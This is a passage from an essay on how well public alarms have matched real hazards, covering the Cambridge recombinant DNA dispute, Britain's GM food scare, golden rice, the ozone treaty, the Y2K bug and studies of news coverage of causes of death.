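The sharpest public dispute was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) traces the city's involvement to a local newspaper story in June 1976 about "Biohazards at Harvard", which reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He had long enjoyed fighting the university and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking, but he also asked why such work belonged in one of the country's most densely populated cities. When Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if it happened in his own town, the dean conceded that he would sympathise with the mayor.

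The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion* by Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists who opposed the laboratory. The council later extended the moratorium and appointed a board of residents, including a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few extra restrictions. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci's last attempt at a complete ban failed and the council adopted the board's proposals.

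Some scientists resented the delay, but the local rules later attracted companies. In 1980 the biotechnology firm Biogen chose Cambridge over neighbouring cities partly because, an executive said, the battle there "has been fought". A rival, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville next door, which had no rules, and gave up after 200 worried residents came to a meeting. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had their own regulations, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that scientists credit the hearings for the cluster. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology must also deserve much of the credit, but Biogen's internal papers support the claim that predictable rules mattered.

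### Why the scientists changed their minds

Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had been growing since the 1920s. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. K-12 does not settle in a healthy gut, and a bacterium needs several traits working together to spread an illness. By the end of that year biologists had carried out more than 250 studies with recombinant molecules and seen no sign of harm. They were also finding that bacteria sometimes exchange and recombine DNA in nature.

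The disputed research itself produced one reassuring discovery. Biologists using recombinant DNA found that animal genes contain interruptions, which animal cells can edit out but bacteria cannot. A stray animal gene was therefore unlikely to produce a working protein in *E. coli*, let alone a dangerous one.

To test one of the feared accidents directly, NIH scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the complete DNA of a mouse virus into E. coli K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Opponents had sued to stop the experiment. The results supported a change of opinion that had largely happened by the time they appeared in 1979.

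The NIH relaxed its rules from January 1979 and then revised them about every three months. That July, Berg (1979) wrote to a German official that the original concerns had "largely, been laid to rest". Talbot noted in 1983 that laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones in ten years without demonstrating any hazard.

The historian Susan Wright has argued that competition and commercial interest also drove the relaxation of the rules, and that the Falmouth participants agreed on less than scientists later claimed. They had mainly considered whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, which left some risks to laboratory workers unresolved. Companies did have reasons to want looser rules, but Berg and his colleagues had described their fears precisely enough for others to check, and forty more years of laboratory work have not revived them.

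The episode was a false alarm, a warning that leads to fear or action over a hazard later shown to be minor or absent. Part of the alarm was avoidable, because Anderson and another British scientist had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 rarely passes on plasmids. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH during the dispute, later expressed regret in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the rules had been drawn up without enough advice from experts on infection. He still thought the scientists had been right to pause, because the risk was uncertain.

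The delay seems to have done little harm. The full moratorium lasted about seven months, though strict rules hampered some laboratories for four years. Walter Gilbert of Harvard had to take his insulin work to a British biological warfare laboratory with suitable containment. Genentech avoided the problem by building its insulin genes chemically, which the rules did not cover, and American regulators approved the resulting drug in 1982.

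### Modified food in Britain

Britain's first modified foods caused little trouble. In 1995–6 two supermarket chains began selling paste made from modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cost less than the ordinary kind and sold well. In *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a study for Parliament, Durant and Lindsey (2000) argue that two events in 1996 changed the public mood. In March, after ministers had spent years telling people that beef was safe, the government announced that a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, had probably come from eating cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". In the autumn, American soya and maize began to arrive with modified and ordinary crops mixed together, so shoppers could not easily avoid the modified kind.

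In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said on television that modified potatoes had damaged rats' immune systems. The potatoes carried a snowdrop gene for a protein poisonous to insects. The institute suspended him for announcing results that other scientists had not reviewed. On 12 February 1999 the *Guardian* published a letter from about 20 scientists supporting him, and modified food led the national news for eight to ten days.

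Durant and Lindsey analysed coverage from January to June 1999. In January a quarter of the articles on modified food also mentioned BSE. Political reporters wrote more of the news stories than anyone else, and science specialists never wrote more than 15% of them. The tone depended less on whether a newspaper was a tabloid or a broadsheet than on whether it was campaigning. When the prime minister, Tony Blair, said that he ate modified food, the *Mirror* called him "The Prime Monster", while the *Telegraph* reported calmly that he had given the food his blessing.

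Pusztai's evidence was weak. He had fed different diets to groups of only six rats, and the diets differed in more than the inserted gene. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, concluded in June 1999 that the work was too flawed to support any conclusions. *The Lancet* published part of the study that October, although some reviewers protested. When the Society reported again in 2002, it found no evidence that modified food had harmed anyone, but discussed possible risks to babies. spiked's *GM food* (2002), an opinion piece hostile to the campaigners, lists the headlines that followed, including "Fears for babies from GM milk".

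### What the scare changed

Researchers can seldom test the theory of social amplification on a real scare, because they need a survey taken before an event that nobody can predict. Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002), in *The media and genetically modified foods*, surveyed British attitudes to modified food before, during and after the surge in media coverage in spring 1999. People's sense of the risk rose with the coverage and fell back as it declined. Their sense of the benefits fell and did not recover. Their trust in regulators did not change.

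The theory predicts the rise and fall in perceived risk. The lasting loss of perceived benefit is more interesting because it suggests why shoppers might keep avoiding a food they no longer feared. Most modified crops were designed to help farmers, so shoppers had little reason to want them back. Trust may have held steady because BSE had already damaged it. A February 1999 poll found that most people did not trust ministers on food safety.

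Three rounds of a survey cannot separate the effect of the newspaper coverage from the effect of the events it reported, such as supermarkets removing modified food from their shelves. Frewer and colleagues described the loss of perceived benefit as apparently permanent, but they published within about three years of the scare, too soon to know whether it would last.

The economic and political effects lasted. British food companies dropped modified ingredients within months, and the supermarkets withdrew the popular tomato paste. The European Union approved no new modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004, and in June 1999 several governments declared that they would block approvals until the rules were stricter. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay. European farmers still grow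 very little modified food, but they feed their animals large quantities of imported modified soya.

### What the crops have done

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 studies of modified crops. It found no substantiated evidence that the foods on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones. The committee also compared long-term trends in cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, coeliac disease, autism and food allergies in North America, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten little. It found no differences that it could link to the food. National trends could hide a small or slow effect, as the committee acknowledged and the history of leaded petrol shows.

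Later work supports the committee. Researchers funded by the European Union fed a modified maize to rats for two years and reported in 2019 that it had done no harm. In 2018, Elisa Pellegrino and colleagues combined 21 years of field data and found that modified maize contained about 29% less of the poisons that moulds produce, mainly because insects had damaged it less.

Testing has also caught a hazard. In the 1990s a seed company put a gene from Brazil nuts into soya to improve it as animal feed. Tests on blood from people with nut allergies showed that the new protein would probably make them ill, and the company abandoned the product. Modification can create a dangerous food, and the evidence of safety applies only to the crops that companies tested and sold.

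The best-documented harm from modified crops is to farming. Many of these crops tolerate glyphosate, a weedkiller, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. American farmers relied on it so heavily that resistant weeds evolved, including Palmer amaranth, which can grow taller than a person and choke a cotton field. Some farmers then turned to crops that tolerate dicamba, an older weedkiller that drifts easily, and in 2017 drift damaged about 3.6 million acres of other farmers' soya. Weeds also become resistant where farmers overuse a weedkiller on ordinary crops, but the modified crops encouraged the overuse. Crops that make their own insecticide have mostly let farmers spray less.

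The weedkiller may also affect health. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while American and European regulators judged it unlikely to cause cancer at the levels people encounter. Campaigners had warned in the 1990s about resistant weeds, but claims that the food itself was poisonous drew more attention.

### Golden rice and the cost of delay

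Rejecting a technology can also do harm, though the victims are hard to identify. The most disputed example is golden rice, which contains added genes that make beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds children and makes them more likely to die of infections. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the rice in 2000, and their institutions arranged for poor farmers to use it without a licence fee.

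The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life since 2002 because of the delay in approving golden rice. They started with the illness and death that vitamin A deficiency causes, made assumptions about how many people would have eaten the rice and how much it would have helped, and added up the benefit lost for each year of delay.

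The starting date is the weakest part of the estimate. The 2000 version of the rice contained little beta-carotene, and scientists announced a version with about 23 times as much only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross it into local varieties. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the plants still yielded less than ordinary rice, and that breeding problems explained the delay better than activists did. If the rice had not been ready until 2008, the loss over the decade would have been well under half the estimate.

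The size of the benefit is uncertain too. Alexander Stein and colleagues calculated in 2006 that golden rice could remove between about 9% and 59% of India's burden of vitamin A deficiency, depending on how many people ate it and how well their bodies used it. Earlier trials had found that vitamin A supplements cut child deaths by about a quarter, but a trial of about a million Indian children, published in 2013, found a reduction of only about 4%, which could have been due to chance. Supplements and fortified food also reach many of the same children.

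Opposition caused some of the delay to golden rice. Vandals destroyed a trial field in the Philippines in 2013. The Philippine government approved commercial planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 after a petition by farmers and campaigners, including Greenpeace. By then the plant existed and regulators had judged it safe, so earlier breeding problems cannot explain that halt. The harm from opposition is probably real but much smaller than 1.4 million lost years of life, and nobody has a reliable figure.

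An estimate for insect-resistant cowpeas avoids part of this difficulty because it covers a single year. Wesseler and colleagues calculated in 2017 that each year of delay in approving the crop in Nigeria would lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths, which is still a thirtyfold range.

### Control, labels and consent

Many opponents of modified food would say they worried less about illness than about a few companies owning the seed supply, governments that seemed close to those companies, and eating something they had not chosen. Slovic thinks death counts leave out such concerns, and a feeding trial cannot resolve them. In 1999 British newspapers attacked the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, over his interests in biotechnology, and that complaint would have been just as fair if the food had been harmless.

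Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, blames Asilomar for part of the neglect. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), she argues that the meeting reinforced the idea that scientific experts should set the rules and focus mainly on physical risk. Disputes over patents and farmers' livelihoods then took scientists by surprise. The organisers had warning, since Science for the People sent the meeting an open letter demanding public participation, but the participants never formally discussed it. Still, the questions about gut bacteria in 1975 needed experts, and settling who should own seeds would not have made the K-12 strain safer.

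Some evidence suggests that having a choice affects alarm. British shoppers bought the labelled tomato paste but objected to soya that had first arrived unlabelled, although BSE came between the two and may explain much of the difference. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found in 2018 that after the US state of Vermont required labels on modified food, opposition there fell by 19% relative to the rest of the country. Labels can also keep a food off the market. European rules on labelling modified ingredients took effect in September 1998 and became stricter in 2004, and most European shops prefer not to stock food that needs such a label.

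Objections to corporate control explain less of the opposition to golden rice, which came from public researchers and was free to poor farmers. Some opponents feared that it would open the way for commercial crops, a political reason to refuse a food that might help the people who eat it. Critics had a fair complaint about consent in one case, when researchers fed golden rice to Chinese schoolchildren without properly telling their parents that it was modified. A journal retracted the study for that reason in 2015, although a bowl of the rice had supplied a useful amount of vitamin A. But a ban also overrides consent, because farmers and families who want the crop cannot choose it.

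## Ozone depletion and the year-2000 bug, alarms that were followed by action

After the alarm of 1974, biologists could go on testing recombinant bacteria because the bacteria were still in their laboratories. An alarm is harder to judge when people respond by removing the hazard, because if little harm follows, the hazard may have been minor or the response may have worked. Arthur (2000), in *The last word on Y2K*, illustrated this with a joke about a German town that hires "rat preventers" just before the year 1000, sees no rats, and then complains to them about the cost.

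A quiet outcome alone cannot show whether a hazard was serious, because serious and minor hazards both end quietly if the response works. Someone who began with even odds should still have even odds. Places that did nothing offer better evidence. Suppose an unprepared country would escape trouble 20% of the time if the hazard were serious and 95% of the time if it were minor. One unprepared country that escapes trouble then lowers the probability that the hazard was serious from 50% to about 17%. But if there is an even chance that somebody had quietly fixed the problem there, the probability falls only to about 38%.

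Researchers can also test how the hazard works, look for harm that appeared before the response took effect, and check whether the damage fades as its cause does. All three are possible for ozone, but the evidence for the year-2000 computer bug is much patchier.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that burns skin and causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy this ozone. CFCs are so unreactive that almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. They drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. That oxygen atom then combines with a free oxygen atom, leaving the chlorine able to react with another ozone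 molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules.

The alarm about CFCs came before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. Spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC use and were easy to give up. Richard Benedick, later the chief American treaty negotiator, wrote that the US market for spray cans fell by nearly two-thirds. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans from 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway also acted, but most of Europe did little.

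DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Robert Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded petrol, but DuPont, unlike the lead industry, did not control the research. Government laboratories and universities in several countries were studying the stratosphere, and anyone could check their results.

Those results were unsettled for a decade. The US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual ozone loss of 16.5% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984, as chemists revised their measurements of reaction speeds. Public interest faded once the spray cans were gone. Meanwhile, companies used more CFCs in air conditioners, foams and solvents, and by the mid-1980s world production was back at about its 1974 level.

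### The hole and the treaty

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s (equivalent to a layer 3 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure) to below 200. No model had predicted such a loss. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but software had flagged them as possible errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them.

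The cause of the loss was less clear, and some scientists suspected a change in the winds. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that chemical reactions on clouds in the very cold Antarctic stratosphere convert harmless chlorine compounds into forms that attack ozone. Measurements from a NASA research aircraft that flew into the hole in August and September 1987 showed that ozone dropped sharply where levels of chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone, rose.

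Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two weeks before NASA announced the findings. It required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Later amendments required rich countries to phase out CFCs by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well.

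### Estimating the harm avoided

CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so no country could escape the hazard or show what would have happened without action. Scientists have to compare the real atmosphere with a simulated one. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) ran a climate and chemistry model in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3% a year.

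In that simulation, the world had lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Antarctic losses lasted all year instead of only in spring. In the 2050s the air above the tropics became cold enough for the ozone-destroying chemistry seen over Antarctica, and ozone in the lower stratosphere there collapsed. By 2060 summer sunlight in northern mid-latitudes was more than twice as strong at burning skin as before.

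To estimate how many skin cancers ozone loss would cause, researchers calculate the extra ultraviolet light at each latitude and compare skin cancer rates in sunnier and less sunny places. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that the Montreal Protocol and its amendments would prevent about 443 million skin cancers, 2.3 million skin cancer deaths and 63 million cataracts among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the treaty would prevent about two million skin cancers a year worldwide by 2030.

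These totals overstate what the treaty achieved, because they assume that governments would otherwise have done nothing for a century as the ozone disappeared. A later treaty would have avoided part of the same harm. The totals also assume that people would not have spent more time indoors as ultraviolet radiation increased.

A 2015 simulation by Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues covers a shorter period, so it depends less on such assumptions. They calculated that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013, and that a hole would have opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. NASA Earth Observatory quotes Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, as saying he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

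### Recovery up to 2026

If chlorine from CFCs caused the hole, the hole should shrink as the chlorine declines. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their earlier level, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In 2016 Solomon and colleagues found that the September hole had shrunk by about 4 million square kilometres since 2000, and attributed at least half of the shrinkage to the fall in chlorine and bromine.

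The ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the long-term trend, because the weather has a large effect. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992. At its greatest, it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). In 2026 a strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 25 million square kilometres in the peak season. NOAA (2026), the US weather and oceans agency, reported that the hole would have been roughly 3 to 5 million square kilometres larger with the chemical levels of 2000. That comparison also relies on knowing the chemistry, which scientists have checked in several independent ways.

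The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next assessment may revise those dates, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the release date for its full report.

The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, and leaks of these chemicals are one threat to recovery. Governments had assumed that about 0.5% of this production leaks. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery* (2026) estimates that 3.6% typically does, enough to delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by about seven years (range six to eleven).

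### How two-digit dates fail

When computer memory was expensive, programmers stored years as two digits, so 1998 became 98. Many expected their programs to be replaced before 2000. Suppose a program pays a pension to anyone aged 65 or over and finds a person's age by subtracting the birth year from the current year. For a woman born in 1934, it calculates 99 − 34 = 65 in 1999, and she gets her pension. In January 2000 it calculates 00 − 34 = −34, and the payments stop. Programmers could fix this by storing all four digits or by adding a rule to treat 00 as 2000.

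Nobody seriously disputed that the year-2000 bug caused failures. A US missile warning system malfunctioned in 1993 when testers set its clocks forward to 2000, according to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*. In 1998 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reported failures in systems that were already handling dates after 2000.

Nobody knew how many failures would matter. Much of the fear concerned embedded systems, the chips inside lifts, power stations and medical equipment. Consultants and officials worried that these chips would fail together, and that one failure would set off others through the power and telephone networks.

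### What people spent and what broke

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) estimated that the United States had spent $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates range from about $200 billion for private companies alone to $500 billion in total. The estimates are rough partly because organisations also used the deadline to replace old equipment they would soon have replaced anyway.

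The International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000) lists examples of what went wrong. All 18 of the Hong Kong police's breath-testing instruments stopped giving results. An apartment building in South Korea lost its heat and hot water. Some kidney dialysis machines failed to disinfect themselves properly, though nobody reported an injury. Calls between Zambia and Malawi failed. In the United States, faults delayed some Medicare payments and degraded a spy satellite system.

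The number of glitches on these lists depends partly on how hard each country looked. Sweden, which had a comprehensive reporting system, recorded 87. According to the Senate committee, 32 countries reported none to the center's website, although reliable news services had found many there.

Some failures were also hard to see. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January to May 2000 and so misjudged their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. It wrongly placed more than 150 women in the low-risk group, and four of them later had babies with the condition.

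### The case that much of the money was wasted

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in newspaper columns in 1999 that the bug would do little damage. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) accepted that critical systems, such as aircraft navigation, needed repair. For almost everything else he recommended "fix on failure", which meant correcting faults as they appeared, as organisations did with other bugs.

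His main evidence is places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year. The only Italian failures on the center's list were date errors in the courts of Naples and Venice. Many small businesses in the English-speaking countries had also done nothing, and few reported trouble.

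Quiggin also estimated the number of failures in 2000 from the number in 1999, when many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that about 35% of failures would come before January, which implies that about twice as many would come in 2000. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, he concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was zero.

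This argument works well against predictions of collapse but less well against predictions of smaller failures. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, so the record cannot rule out about six in 2000. Organisations had also been repairing their systems for years, which partly explains why 1999 was quiet.

Quiggin attributes the overspending to lopsided blame. Managers who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money and could be sued if anything broke, while those who checked everything could always say that the checks had worked. Lawsuits are a greater threat in the English-speaking countries, where the alarm was also strongest. These incentives make waste likely, but they don't establish how much there was.

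### The case that the repairs spread

*Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2017) offers a different explanation for Italy. At a meeting of Y2K managers in January 2000, the management scholar Stuart Umpleby learned that multinational companies had repaired equipment wherever they operated and had worked with their local suppliers. When Italy's coordinator began checking the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems for power grids, pipelines and water networks, so a fix could spread quickly from one country to another.

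Late starters also paid less. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported that in 1996 experts had put the cost of repairing a line of business software at $1 to $2, but that automated tools eventually cut it to a few pennies. The center's index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each country, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Cheaper repairs could explain much of that gap, though probably not all.

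Quiggin replied that if early starters had really needed to check vast numbers of individual devices, late starters could not have borrowed their results. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the early checks showed which kinds of device were safe to ignore. He asked why Australia should not have waited too. That is a good question for schools and small firms, but somebody had to do the early checking, and electricity companies and banks were in a poor position to wait.

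Some organisations never made the repairs, and they provide more useful evidence than Italy does. Gambia's income tax system, Rwanda's customs system and the billing system of a small Zimbabwean town all failed. Officials went back to working by hand, as did staff at a power station in Kazakhstan that could not afford new computers. These cases confirm that old administrative software would have failed widely. Most of the failures were manageable, which supports Quiggin's argument, but the systems were small. The American Medicare programme handled nearly a billion claims a year and could not have switched to paper for long.

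In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. The Senate committee reported that tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. People who warned that lifts and power stations would stop were wrong about the hardware, and repairs cannot explain the low failure rate in tests.

### How much confidence each verdict deserves

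It is close to certain that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer and that the treaty prevented much greater losses. The damage had begun before governments acted, aircraft measured the chemistry inside the hole, and the chlorine has since fallen. The number of cancers avoided is much less certain, because it depends on how people and governments would have behaved without the treaty.

Payroll, benefits and banking programs needed repair for the year-2000 bug, and the failures of unrepaired systems are good evidence of that. The fear about embedded chips, however, was mostly a false alarm. Organisations probably wasted a good deal of money on things such as checking microwave ovens, which Quiggin saw recommended at a government body whose board he sat on. Estimates of the total waste are largely guesses. Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that the research company IDC put worldwide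 overspending at $70 billion. The chairman of New Zealand's readiness commission objected that the figure came from comparisons with countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which relied less on computers.

Even if the spending was clearly wasteful in hindsight, the decision to spend could still have been reasonable at the time. American output was about $9.6 trillion in 1999. If doing nothing had carried a 10% chance of losing a tenth of that, the expected loss would have been $96 billion, close to what the country spent. But an expected loss of that size justifies only repairs that reduced the risk, and most of the risk was probably in a minority of systems.

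Better evidence on the bug existed for a while. Programmers routinely ran old software with the clock set forward, so large organisations knew which of their programs had failed and how badly. Nobody seems to have pooled those records and published an estimate of what would have happened without repairs. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin says there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits. A software engineer commented on the essay that programmers had found faults that would have disrupted medical tests for patients in Queensland.

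The ozone warnings are easier to judge than those about the year-2000 bug because scientists are still measuring the hazard forty years later, and the way chlorine reacts doesn't depend on how people respond. The bug's main danger passed within weeks, and the damage it might have done depended on how fast people could repair thousands of different systems. Warnings about losing control of AI would be similarly hard to judge if developers acted on them and nothing went wrong.

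## What comparisons across many hazards show

Nuclear power and leaded petrol are famous cases partly because public alarm matched the harm so poorly. They show that such mismatches happen, but not how often. To find that out, researchers have to compare dozens of hazards using the same measures.

### Deaths in the newspapers and in people's minds

Much of this work began with the Oregon group's list of 41 causes of death. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues showed 106 pairs of causes to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans and how many times more. People usually picked the right one when it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they estimated the ratios poorly. The students thought asthma only slightly deadlier than botulism, although it killed over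 900 times as many people. The median student's ratios were off by an average factor of about 22. Other students did better when they compared the frequency of words or occupations in the same way, so difficulty with large numbers cannot explain all of the error.

The researchers also counted the deaths that a local newspaper reported over a year. It reported none from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes, breast cancer and tuberculosis. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times as much space.

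In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic extended the count to two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States, reading alternate months over a year. The papers ran more than three times as many articles about fatal accidents as about deaths from disease, and about three times as many about homicides, although disease killed far more Americans than accidents did and almost 100 times as many as homicide. Coverage in the two papers was very similar, so one editor's habits cannot explain the pattern.

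The correlation of about 0.70 between newspaper coverage and people's estimates became a standard example of the press distorting public beliefs. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, checked whether the finding holds up. He searched 816 articles that cited the 1978 study and found two that had repeated both its analysis of newspaper coverage and its survey of people's estimates, one with 45 people in Germany and one with 85 in Switzerland. He sorted the causes of death into 22 dramatic ones, such as tornadoes, and 17 undramatic ones, such as diabetes. He then compared each cause's rank in the news and in people's estimates with its rank in actual deaths.

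In all three countries the media ranked dramatic causes of death too high, but people's estimates did so only in the original American data. With the three studies combined, the results were five to seven times more likely if drama had no effect on people's estimates than if it did. The estimates followed the deaths people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances much more closely than the news.

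Three small studies aren't conclusive, and comparing ranks doesn't show how large each error was. But Pachur also checked eight sets of estimates without media data, and most of them showed no error specific to dramatic deaths either. So there is strong evidence that newspapers favour dramatic deaths, but only weak evidence that this makes readers misjudge how common those deaths are. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, had already found that people put causes of death in roughly the right order however researchers phrased the question.

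### The over-representation ratio

Dividing a cause's share of news coverage by its share of deaths gives a simple measure of the mismatch. A ratio of 1 means coverage is in proportion to deaths. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) calculated this ratio for 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023, using coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. The 15 causes accounted for 2,350,117 deaths, about 76% of the national total. The three outlets' coverage differed little despite their different politics.

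Heart disease caused 29% of these deaths and received 2.8% of the *New York Times* coverage, about a tenth of its share of deaths. Terrorism killed 16 people, or 0.00068% of the total, and received about 12.4% of the coverage, about 18,000 times its share of deaths.

| Cause of death, US, 2023 | Share of deaths (%) | Share of *New York Times* coverage (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
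| Cancer | 27 | 4.1 | 0.15 |
| Accidents | 7.8 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| Homicide | just under 1 | just over 40 | 43 |
| Terrorism | 0.00068 | about 12.4 | 18,240 |

In a methods note also titled *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, Acisu (2025) explains that the team counted an article only if words linked to the cause of death appeared several times, which excluded most obituaries and passing mentions. This often cut the number of articles by half or more, and reduced Covid-19's share the most. The team then repeated the search across more than 200 American news sources. Cancer and Covid-19 had somewhat larger shares of coverage there and terrorism a slightly smaller one, but the overall pattern was much the same.

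The figure for terrorism is still much less reliable than it looks. The team deliberately included articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts, and 2023 was the year of the Hamas attack on Israel, but the death count covers only the 16 people killed in the United States. The Global Terrorism Index counted 8,352 deaths worldwide that year. Using that number instead would lower the ratio to about 35, but this would be unfair in the other direction, since the counts for other causes would still include only Americans.

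The ratio also depends on the year chosen. Averaged over 2001 to 2023, the September 11 attacks alone account for about 130 American deaths a year, which gives a ratio of about 2,300. Terrorism is heavily over-represented on any of these counts, but the exact ratio deserves little weight.

The homicide ratio may also be too high, because the search terms included "killing", "shooting" and "assault", which turn up in war reports. Acisu thinks false matches occur at similar rates for every cause, but "killing" seems much more likely to produce them than "dialysis". The low figure for heart disease is more trustworthy, since the team used search terms ranging from heart attacks to high blood pressure and still found very little.

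Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease a day, so the headline would be the same every day. Our World in Data attributes the mismatch between causes of death and news coverage mainly to this lack of novelty and to readers' preference for stories about individual people. It also cites evidence that changes in death rates explain only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage.

A very large story can also take space from other risks. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, collected 271,854 American news articles from 2000 to 2021 by searching for general words such as "harm" and "uncertainty" instead of particular hazards. They found 14 events that stood out from ordinary risk news. Only two, the "War on Terror" and Covid-19, spread across several kinds of news at once, and coverage of Covid-19 reduced coverage of other risks. This fits Hilgartner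 and Bosk's idea that newspapers have room for only a limited number of problems.

### When harm arrives as an event

Press coverage seems almost unrelated to harm when we compare causes of death, but more closely related when we compare accidents and other events. Renn, Burns, Kasperson and colleagues (1992) tested the theory of social amplification on 128 hazard events in the United States. For each event, they recorded the physical damage, the number of people exposed and the press coverage. Lay people rated how risky the events seemed, and experts estimated the economic and political effects.

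The volume of coverage was roughly proportional to the physical consequences. Perceived risk, and how likely groups were to mobilise, depended more on how many people an event had exposed than on how many it had killed or injured. William Burns and colleagues later analysed similar events and found that economic losses depended heavily on whether people took the event as a sign of future danger or of incompetent management. This supports the idea of signal value with far more cases than the small Oregon experiments had.

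The two kinds of study are compatible. Among events, worse ones get more attention, but heart disease, like coal smoke and radon, kills steadily without producing discrete events. The sample of 128 is also biased, because a hazard that seldom makes news is unlikely to be on a list of events. The study is therefore more useful for explaining amplification than for showing how many hazards the public overlooks.

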